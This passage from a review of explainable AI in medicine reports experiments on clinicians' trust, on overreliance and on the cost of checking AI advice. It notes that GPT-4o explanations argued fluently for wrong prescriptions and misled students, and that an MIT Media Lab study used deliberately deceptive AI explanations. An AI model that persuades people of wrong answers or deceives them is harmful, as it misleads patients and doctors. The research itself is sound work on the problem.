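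Participants rated written scenarios rather than accepting or rejecting advice about patients, so the study cannot show whether explainability would have led them to make more errors. The size of each coefficient also depends on how widely the scenarios varied that feature, so the figures do not mean that clinicians care six times as much about explanations as about accuracy.

Professionals give a different ranking when researchers ask them directly. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, although the professionals consistently asked for explanations too. People may sincerely rank validation first and still respond more strongly to an explanation when they see one. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More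 Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy outweighed every other attribute for US adults, but they were answering as potential patients and had no advice to check.

### What clinicians ask for

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to use an output within their existing work and what to do next. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance metrics.

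This supports simple displays more than it supports displaying test results. A doctor who reads "right in 80% of cases" still has to decide what to do about a borderline patient. An instruction such as "Admit, or repeat the oxygen reading if the sensor was loose" would be more useful, though it would also need testing. The clinicians left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to institutions, as the critics recommend, but said they had limited legal and organisational support when the AI was uncertain or wrong. The interviews had only 16 participants, so they show what some clinicians want, and they did not test whether getting it would improve decisions.

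Clinicians in a Danish study wanted both explanations and test results. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at an online clinic while they tried a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. The researchers distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that matches the user's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of performance. The psychologists found it helpful to see factors for and against each prediction and a plot of its uncertainty. They also asked for continuing evaluation data and limited their trust to low-risk uses such as screening before an interview. They reviewed synthetic records and had no emergency patients waiting.

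### Where average performance falls short

Even after a successful trial, the doctor does not know which recommendations are wrong. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can help her find them when the data have a clear clinical meaning, such as a patient's glucose level or body mass index rather than a pixel. If the model gives great weight to a reading she knows is wrong, or treats a worrying result as harmless, she has a specific reason to doubt the advice. She can also weigh the explanation against other evidence, as she already does when a scan and a blood test conflict.

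Critics of explanations can accept part of this argument. A simple display of the readings the model received would expose a loose oxygen sensor without explaining how the model had used them. It would not show that the model had given a correct reading too much weight. A faithful explanation might, but the doctor would also need to know how much weight the reading should have had.

A tested model can also fail on new patients. Ghassemi herself warned in 2020 that a new disease or a pandemic could make predictions wrong before developers had updated the model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes how users may wrongly assume that a model which detects pneumonia well on chest scans will also recognise rarer diseases. Trials take time, and Cinà and colleagues note that trial participants often differ from ordinary patients and that trial results can quickly become outdated.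 The warning on a simple display works only if someone has foreseen which kinds of patients the model will fail on.

The two sides draw different lessons from the failure of a well-known pneumonia model. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives but rated asthma patients less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

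Someone who favours testing can reply that the network predicted what its data recorded, which was who died under existing care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needed that care. That is true, but a trial might have revealed the error only by harming patients, and inspecting a readable model is a safer way to find it. Cinà and colleagues recommend using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. Ghassemi's preference for audits supports the same practice, so the disagreement is mainly about what to show the doctor.

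Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They think AI is more like a radiography machine, which hospitals allow only specialists to operate because someone has to understand how such a complex device can fail. In their view, hospitals can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. That answer is weaker in an emergency department, where a doctor may not have time to use both even though the hospital can pay for them.

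### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a scoring rule, avoids the faithfulness problem because people can read it directly, without a second method that approximates it. Interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Cinà and colleagues point to a stroke prediction model by Letham, Rudin and others that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithms and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already used.

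The proposal suits tables of vital signs better than X-rays, where the raw inputs are pixels. Cinà and colleagues accept that some simpler models perform worse and would weigh the loss case by case. An interpretable model can also still persuade people to accept its mistakes. In a talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its weighting formula than when the model was a black box.

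A readable model could still lead to better care than a more accurate opaque one if doctors caught more of the readable model's mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the user with the discriminating explanation made 85.6% of decisions correctly, so an opaque model that she always followed would have to be right more often than that to do better. Testing the models without doctors would miss this benefit, so a fair trial has to compare the decisions doctors make with each model in the time they normally have.

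## The view that it depends on the cost of checking

In the vehicle experiments, a participant could find a mistake by glancing from a bar to a map, but a doctor looking at a red patch on an X-ray has no such quick test. Some researchers think this difference accounts for much of the disagreement about explanations. They think people check advice when checking takes little time and mental effort compared with the alternatives, so an explanation helps only if it reduces that time and effort.

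Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed this idea into a theory and tested it. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, and researchers often blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that overreliance is at least partly a choice, because people do not accept everything a machine suggests. For example, people rarely send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email, and they correct a virtual assistant that misunderstands them.

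### Relying or engaging

Someone who receives advice can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task. Engaging means solving the problem herself or checking the advice, perhaps with the help of an explanation. According to the theory, she weighs the effort of each option against its likely benefits, often unconsciously.

An explanation affects whether people check an AI's advice only if checking with it is much easier than doing the task without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments did not meet this condition. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's written argument took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they judged photographs of food, and the AI explained its answer by listing ingredients, whose calories were about as hard to estimate as those of the whole meal. People inclined to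 accept the advice alone therefore had no new reason to check it.

If the theory is right, explanations should reduce overreliance more when the task is hard, because they save more effort. They should also work better when they are easier to read, and people should check more when a correct answer earns them more.

### Five experiments with mazes

The researchers tested these predictions with 731 people recruited online. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and had to find the one the path reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Participants practised with feedback but received none during the test.

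| Experiment | New participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance or perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the route was highlighted | Highlighting reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 ones |
| 2 | 170 | Written directions instead of highlighting | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
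| 3 | 31 | How obvious the highlighting made a mistake | The most obvious version eliminated overreliance |
| 4 | 114 | Pay of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Higher pay reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The reward people gave up to get an explanation | They gave up more for explanations that saved more effort |

The 25-by-25 result went against the researchers' prediction that highlighting would help there too. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. The contrast between maze sizes is also less certain than it looks. On the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect, highlighting reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 in the largest mazes, 0.92 in the medium mazes and 0.16 in the small ones. But the 95% intervals ran from −0.31 to 2.08 for the medium mazes and from −1.68 to 2.17 for the small ones, so both include 1.74. The experiment therefore shows that highlighting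 helped in hard mazes, but it does not establish that highlighting was useless in easier ones.

The comparison with written directions is better evidence for the theory. Directions such as "left, left, up, right" describe the same route as a highlighted line, but the reader has to trace them through the maze. In both medium and large mazes, participants accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line. The directions did no better than no explanation. Since the directions and the line had the same content, the difference was probably due to the effort of using them.

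In the experiment with obvious mistakes, the line either stopped at the wall or turned blue after crossing it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. They faced only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI when they know it is wrong. Designers could rarely copy this display, because a system would have to detect its own mistakes to colour them, and it could then correct the answer instead.

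The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only a suggestion and earning fewer with both a suggestion and an explanation. The offer changed after each choice until they were nearly indifferent between the two. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most. Still, people valued highlighting in the medium mazes, where it had not clearly reduced overreliance. Apparently an explanation can feel useful because it saves effort, even if it does not help people catch mistakes.

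Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies with questions about Wikipedia text, in which the hard version had five paragraphs instead of one. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text, so the extra paragraphs probably added little effort. That is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. If researchers judge how much effort checking took only after seeing the results, they can explain any failure by saying that the AI's explanation saved too little effort. A convincing test has to measure the effort of checking beforehand.

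### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare a useful explanation to a completed puzzle, which may have taken a long time to solve but takes little time to check. A highlighted route through a maze is also quick to check.

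On this view, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the user can confirm the answer however the model found it. Even faithful highlighting is much less useful for judging whether a film review is positive, because the AI might highlight praise for the special effects and miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible.

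Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies, covering tasks such as fraud detection, pretrial detention and image classification. They thought the explanations allowed verification in only five. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score.

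The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also required the team to outperform the AI, a demanding standard because an explanation can improve decisions without achieving that. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a 2025 reanalysis of earlier experiments, found that how much an explanation can improve people's decisions varies greatly by task. All three kinds of explanation studied reliably improved decisions about detecting deception, although Fok and Weld had classed explanations for a similar task, spotting deceptive reviews, as not allowing verification. Partial clues can evidently be useful too. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and they expect that even a line showing 90% of a maze route would help.

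An explanation can also be enough to confirm a correct answer without being enough to show that an answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may lead to the same exit. The user still has to solve the maze to find out whether the AI chose the wrong exit, which takes longer than reading the explanation.

### A simple rule for when to read

The following rule is an illustration of the cost-benefit argument, with invented numbers. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if:

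**chance the AI is wrong × chance that reading catches the error × loss from an error > price of the reading time**

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, users who read the explanation catch half of those errors, and each uncaught error takes 20 minutes to fix later. Reading the explanation saves an average of 0.10 × 0.50 × 20 = 1 minute per case, so an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read is worth reading.

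Now suppose a queue forms and each of the doctor's minutes becomes three times as valuable because other patients are waiting. Reading a 30-second explanation now takes up time worth as much as 90 seconds before the queue formed, so it is no longer worthwhile. The limit is now 20 seconds, so a 10-second explanation is still worth reading. This assumes that the queue does not also make errors worse. If the doctor had to correct them during the same rush, the time spent on corrections would also be three times as valuable, and the 30-second explanation would still be worth reading.

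Reading explanations also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, the average saving would fall to 30 seconds. A sensible user would then skip more explanations and occasionally accept a mistake she could have caught. Fok and Weld would not call this inappropriate reliance, because they prefer to judge reliance by whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would, rather than by how the case turned out.

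An explanation that is quicker to read can still lose time overall, because readers may catch fewer errors. *HoT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 students had up to two minutes per question to judge whether language models' answers were right. Highlighting the facts used in the reasoning cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the students recognised only 55% of wrong answers with highlighting, compared with 72% without it. With the error rate and loss from the example, the extra missed errors would amount to a loss of about 21 seconds per case, more than the 15 seconds saved.

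The same experiment shows that the rule does not count the right answers that readers reject. The students rejected 16% of right answers with highlighting and 21% without. If they had performed equally well with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have judged about 82% of answers correctly with highlighting and 78% without. They would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. A complete calculation would subtract the harm done when reading an explanation makes people reject good advice.

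A better layout can make checking easier without slowing people down. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary reasoning text with interactive versions with features such as playback controls and problem summaries. People found faulty steps more accurately with the interactive versions, and the time they took, about a minute, did not differ significantly. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long ordinary reasoning traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and often had to check steps against a web search or their own knowledge.

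### Choosing how long to check

The rule treats reading as all or nothing, but people can also check for longer or shorter times. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice mathematically. The longer a user checks, the more likely she is to find an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If she balances her time perfectly against the cost of missed errors, the share of cases in which an error slips through is:

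**κ / (c − R)**

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, c is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of repairing it. The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula. Making errors easier to find reduces the errors that the user misses. A more accurate AI saves her time but does not reduce those errors, as long as it still makes enough mistakes to be worth checking.

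In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. A rational user would let errors through in 5/590, or about 0.85%, of cases. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, that means checking for about 12 minutes. By the same reasoning, if a queue makes her time three times as valuable but a missed error does no more harm than before, she should check for about seven minutes and let errors through in 2.6% of cases, about three times as many. Time pressure can therefore let more errors through even when the user acts rationally.

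### Whether people really weigh the costs

People may not weigh whether checking is worth the effort, even unconsciously. They may instead anchor on the AI's answer, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) cites psychological experiments in which mental load and time pressure contributed to anchoring. An anchored doctor would not be deciding whether to check, because the advice would already have shaped her thinking. Habit could have a similar effect if she has accepted hundreds of earlier recommendations without trouble.

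*Deciding Fast and Slow* also describes a theory that reconciles the two views by treating insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. If the theory is right, people should adjust more when accuracy matters more. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the mazes, but Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, found much weaker effects in tasks without AI. They tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for several biases, including anchoring, and offered some of them a bonus worth more than a month's income. Those students took about 40% longer to respond, but error rates stayed between 40% and 90%. Their performance improved significantly on only one task, a test of whether people resist an intuitive wrong answer.

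Enke and colleagues suggest that many participants lacked the right approach to the problems, so trying harder did not help. This fits Fok and Weld's argument. Paying someone to look for mistakes will help her catch more of them if she can see a line cross a wall, but a doctor who does not know how to judge a heatmap will gain little from looking at it for longer.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested incentives with AI advice. Their model predicts that a person will accept the advice if:

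**AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)**

Suppose solving a case herself takes the doctor two minutes, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one are together worth 20 minutes to her. She will accept the AI's answer unless she is over ten percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. If a queue triples the value of her two minutes, the margin grows to 30 points. She could then be unbiased and still follow an AI that she knows is less accurate than she is.

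In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. The other two groups earned three pence, plus a bonus for solving images correctly themselves. One could earn the bonus on any image, and the other only on images where the AI was less confident.

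| | Accepted the AI's answer without trying the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on any image | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was less confident | 20% | 65.3% |

Participants responded to the incentives, as the theory predicts, but their accuracy barely changed, partly because some exploited the bonuses. When a bonus was available on every image, people often chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, and some admitted doing it for the money. Both bonuses also made people accept less advice on images where the AI was better than they were. The targeted bonus worked best on images where people were better than the AI, raising accuracy on those from 50% to 57%, but participants finished fewer images and reported more mental effort.

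### When people misjudge the error rate

Even someone who sensibly weighs the effort of checking against its benefit will check too little if she overestimates the AI's reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A long explanation can therefore discourage checking both by taking more time to read and by making the answer seem more likely to be correct.

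Lijo's model suggests that overconfidence does much more harm than excessive caution. Suppose the AI in his example is wrong in 10% of cases, but a user thinks it is wrong in only 1%. She saves about 12 minutes of working time per task, but the extra missed errors leave her and everyone else 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If she overestimates the error rate by the same factor, the loss is only seven minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment on checking financial briefs, using an AI reviewer instead of people. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

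Users also need to know which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no information about a language model's uncertainty checked right and wrong answers about equally often. With one kind of uncertainty display, people targeted their checking better, but they still reported searching the internet for only 51% of wrong answers, compared with 40% of right ones.

Explanations do not necessarily direct attention in this way. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who used ChatGPT's explanations to check factual claims spent similar amounts of time whether the explanations were right or wrong. When the explanation was wrong, they judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw retrieved evidence instead. Readers can check a claim against evidence, but an explanation may only make the model's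 mistake more convincing.

### Who saves the time and who pays for the error

The rule for reading explanations assumes that the person who saves time by skipping one also bears the harm from any error. In an emergency department, the doctor saves the time but the patient suffers most of the harm. Suppose the doctor bears only five minutes of the 20-minute loss in the earlier example. Reading the explanation then saves an average of one minute across everyone affected, but only 15 seconds for the doctor. Since it takes 30 seconds to read, she has no personal reason to read it, even on a quiet shift.

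In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict between workers and institutions. In their illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker therefore checks less than the institution would like, even if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. A small difference in a worker's ability to check can also determine whether she checks carefully or not at all. Using AI can then make her work less valuable to the institution while making her job easier.

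Quicker checking would narrow this conflict because a worker with little at stake might still spend a few seconds on it. An employer could also give her more reason to care about errors, but the image experiment shows that a crude bonus can easily reward workers for only appearing to check. Neither remedy helps much if the explanation contains nothing she can check.

### From mazes to diagnoses

Maze routes are unusually easy to check because anyone can see a line cross a wall and every maze has a definite answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the explanations accurate by design, so a wrong suggestion always came with a visible mistake. They acknowledge that real explanations are less reliable and that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

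Many diagnoses lack these advantages. The doctor can confirm every reason given for admitting the patient with suspected pneumonia, but the patient might still recover safely at home. Only the patient's later condition will show whether he needed to be in hospital, and even that depends partly on chance and treatment. Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually do not help people verify the AI's answer.

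An explanation may still expose a serious fault. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think such clear warnings are rare because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. A doctor who notices the fault may then wrongly reject the advice, or she must work through the case herself, which saves no time.

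Time pressure makes the problem worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time for lists of influential factors for individual patients and wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. So when an explanation is slow to read and hard to check, the cost-benefit theory leads to the same advice as the case for tested performance.

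Explanations can make an AI's output easier to check in some medical tasks. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who look for arousals, or brief disturbances, in sleep recordings. The AI marked possible arousals in the signals, where users could inspect them. All the participants said that explanations helped them validate its output, and one worked 1.5 times faster than with an AI that gave none. That participant praised the explained AI because people could rely on it to have marked everything important. But to find arousals that the AI missed, someone still has to look through the rest of the recording.

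## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Most explanations are harder to judge than the marks on a sleep recording, and they matter most when the advice is wrong. Explanations that calibrate trust should lead people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice, while explanations that only persuade should lead them to accept more of both.

An early study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that such studies used older forms of explanation, such as heatmaps and lists of influential factors. Language models now write fluent arguments for their answers, and recent experiments have tested these arguments on medical students, doctors and the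 public.

### An experiment with prescriptions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for patients described in writing. Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five drugs to choose from and one correct answer, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that chose the right drug in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

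Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. About half saw only the advice, while the others also read a paragraph of medical reasoning. Students earned more when they put more points on the correct drug. "Accuracy" here means the share of points on the correct drug, so it measures belief as well as choice. The table shows accuracy after students had seen the advice.

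| Cases | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI right, student's first answer wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student's first answer right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. Much of the damage from wrong advice occurred even without explanations, since students who had started with the right answer put only 35.7% on it after the AI recommended another drug without explaining why. Adding an explanation lowered that by another 14 points. When the AI was right, an explanation helped students who had started with the wrong answer by almost the same amount.

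Average accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, because explanations could help in more decisions than they could harm. Judging from the averages, the student's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right in about 28 of every 100 decisions, while the reverse was true in only about 9.

Explanations that help students could make a more knowledgeable reader less accurate, even if both find them equally persuasive. Suppose an experienced doctor's first answer is right in 90% of the cases that the AI gets right and in 60% of the cases that it gets wrong. If explanations swayed her as much as they swayed the students, they would lower her average accuracy by about one percentage point, because she makes few mistakes that the AI could correct and gives many right answers that it could overturn.

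The balance also depends on how much harm each error does. With this AI, the students' gains were about three and a half times their losses. If a mistake caused by a misleading explanation did more than three and a half times as much harm as a mistake that an explanation prevented, the students' patients would have been better off without explanations.

### Persuasion or poorer judgement

Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations also made students worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased how far students moved their points towards the AI's choice by 0.077 when that choice was wrong but by only 0.023 when it was right, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a student who already favours the right drug has little room to move further towards it. This is probably why students moved further towards wrong advice than right advice even without explanations.

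Another of their measures allows for each student's initial view by calculating how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the AI was to change her mind as much as the real students did. Explanations raised this figure from 83.9% to 88.2% for right advice and from 75.8% to 79.2% for wrong advice. The AI's true accuracy was about 73%, so students gave its advice too much weight even without an explanation. Explanations raised the figure by a similar amount in both cases, which is good evidence that explanations persuade, but weaker evidence that students lost whatever ability they had to spot bad advice.

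The researchers attribute the persuasion to how language models work. GPT-4o wrote each explanation to support its own answer, with no access to the correct one, so it could sound equally fluent whether the answer was right or wrong. A reader who takes fluent writing as a sign of a correct diagnosis will then be misled whenever the diagnosis is wrong. Students also became more certain when they read explanations of wrong advice, which could make a doctor less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

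Showing uncertainty did not solve the problem. About half the students saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. These students lost 6.6 points when wrong advice came with an explanation, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues infer that a convincing argument cancels the warning in the percentages, but the difference between the two losses is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

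An exploratory analysis divided students by how often their first answers were right and how sure they were. Students who were often wrong but sure of themselves gained 14.9 points from explanations of right advice and lost 3.7 from explanations of wrong advice. Students who were often right but unsure gained only 3.6 points and lost 12.4. Persuasive explanations seem to have removed doubts that were useful when the AI was wrong. The paper's term for this second group is "humble experts", but they were experts only compared with their classmates.

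Khanna and colleagues also estimate the worldwide value of different policies on explanations, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 for each error. The estimates come from a model, not from measured benefits to patients, and they contain a mistake. On those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 points is worth about $182 billion a year, a hundred times the $1.82 billion in the paper.

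A more serious problem is that the paper appears to compare policies using averages over different groups of physicians. It credits explaining only to less competent physicians with a gain of 4.7 points, against 3.3 points for explaining to everyone. But the 4.7 points appear to be the average gain among the physicians who receive explanations, who make up only half the total. Averaged over all physicians, the gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the gain from explaining to everyone. The estimate for showing explanations only when the AI is confident seems to have the same flaw. The experiment gives good reasons to suspect that explanations help some physicians more than others, but it does not establish that either selective policy would improve care.

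### Clinicians who look at images

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of explanation on nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of the model's training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

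The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days when explanations were added, but that change was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. They had not trained to estimate age by eye, since in practice they take measurements from the scan.

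An estimate in days is rarely simply right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's estimate with the clinician's own first estimate. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when it was closer to the truth and did not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful benefit. Participants also always saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the small improvement.

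Clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not match its influence on them.

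Clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But times varied so much among the ten clinicians that the experiment could easily have missed a delay of several seconds, which would matter in a queue of patients.

A larger study of skin disease, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lay people's accuracy changed most with explanations from a language model, rising by about 13% when the AI was right and falling by about 21% when it was wrong.

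The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. However, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. Their medical knowledge seems to have protected them from bad explanations, but good explanations don't seem to have helped them. People also often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than specific ones. A vague rationale gives a reader less to check, so a developer who chooses explanations by how convincing users find them may choose the least useful ones.

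In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu observes that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the ones it misleads most easily. In the prescribing experiment, however, misleading explanations did the most harm to students who were relatively capable but unsure. Knowledge may protect readers only if they are confident enough to use it, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the task and the participants' training.

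Novices do not always benefit even from correct explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the students evidently did not reliably notice when explanations were misleading. Their confidence was also not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

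### Written arguments for a prediction

Doctors with urgent cases might prefer a few sentences of prose to a chart, and language models can write them for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

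None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but an exploratory analysis suggests this did not help them because they also followed wrong predictions more often. In some conditions, that increase was larger than the increase for right predictions. With predictions alone, participants showed a fair ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

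About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its predictions, and about 31% did so with neutral explanations. With the two persuasive styles, 22.5% and 23.8% did, but these differences were not significant. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text. The explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers started the clock only once the full text was on screen, so the response times leave out much of the reading time that a user with a deadline would also have to spend.

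These explanations were unlikely to expose a mistake because GPT-4o based them on facts that participants could already see in the table. Saying that a student will pass because she studies for five to ten hours a week adds an interpretation, but no new evidence or way to test that interpretation.

Deliberately misleading explanations can do more harm than a wrong verdict alone. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people saw an AI classify statements as true or false, with or without an explanation. Those who read deceptive explanations moved further towards believing misinformation than those who saw only the wrong classification. Medical AI is not designed to deceive, but a reader given a sincere-sounding argument for a wrong diagnosis is in much the same position.

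### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

A language model's reasoning trace might reveal a mistake that a short justification would hide. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong.

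The researchers compared five displays with about 25 people each. One showed only the answer. Each of the others added the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
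| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which shows how well people told right from wrong, was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations. The one-sided explanation also widened the gap, although it made people accept slightly more wrong answers. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade people without informing them and that only two-sided explanations improve their ability to judge answers.

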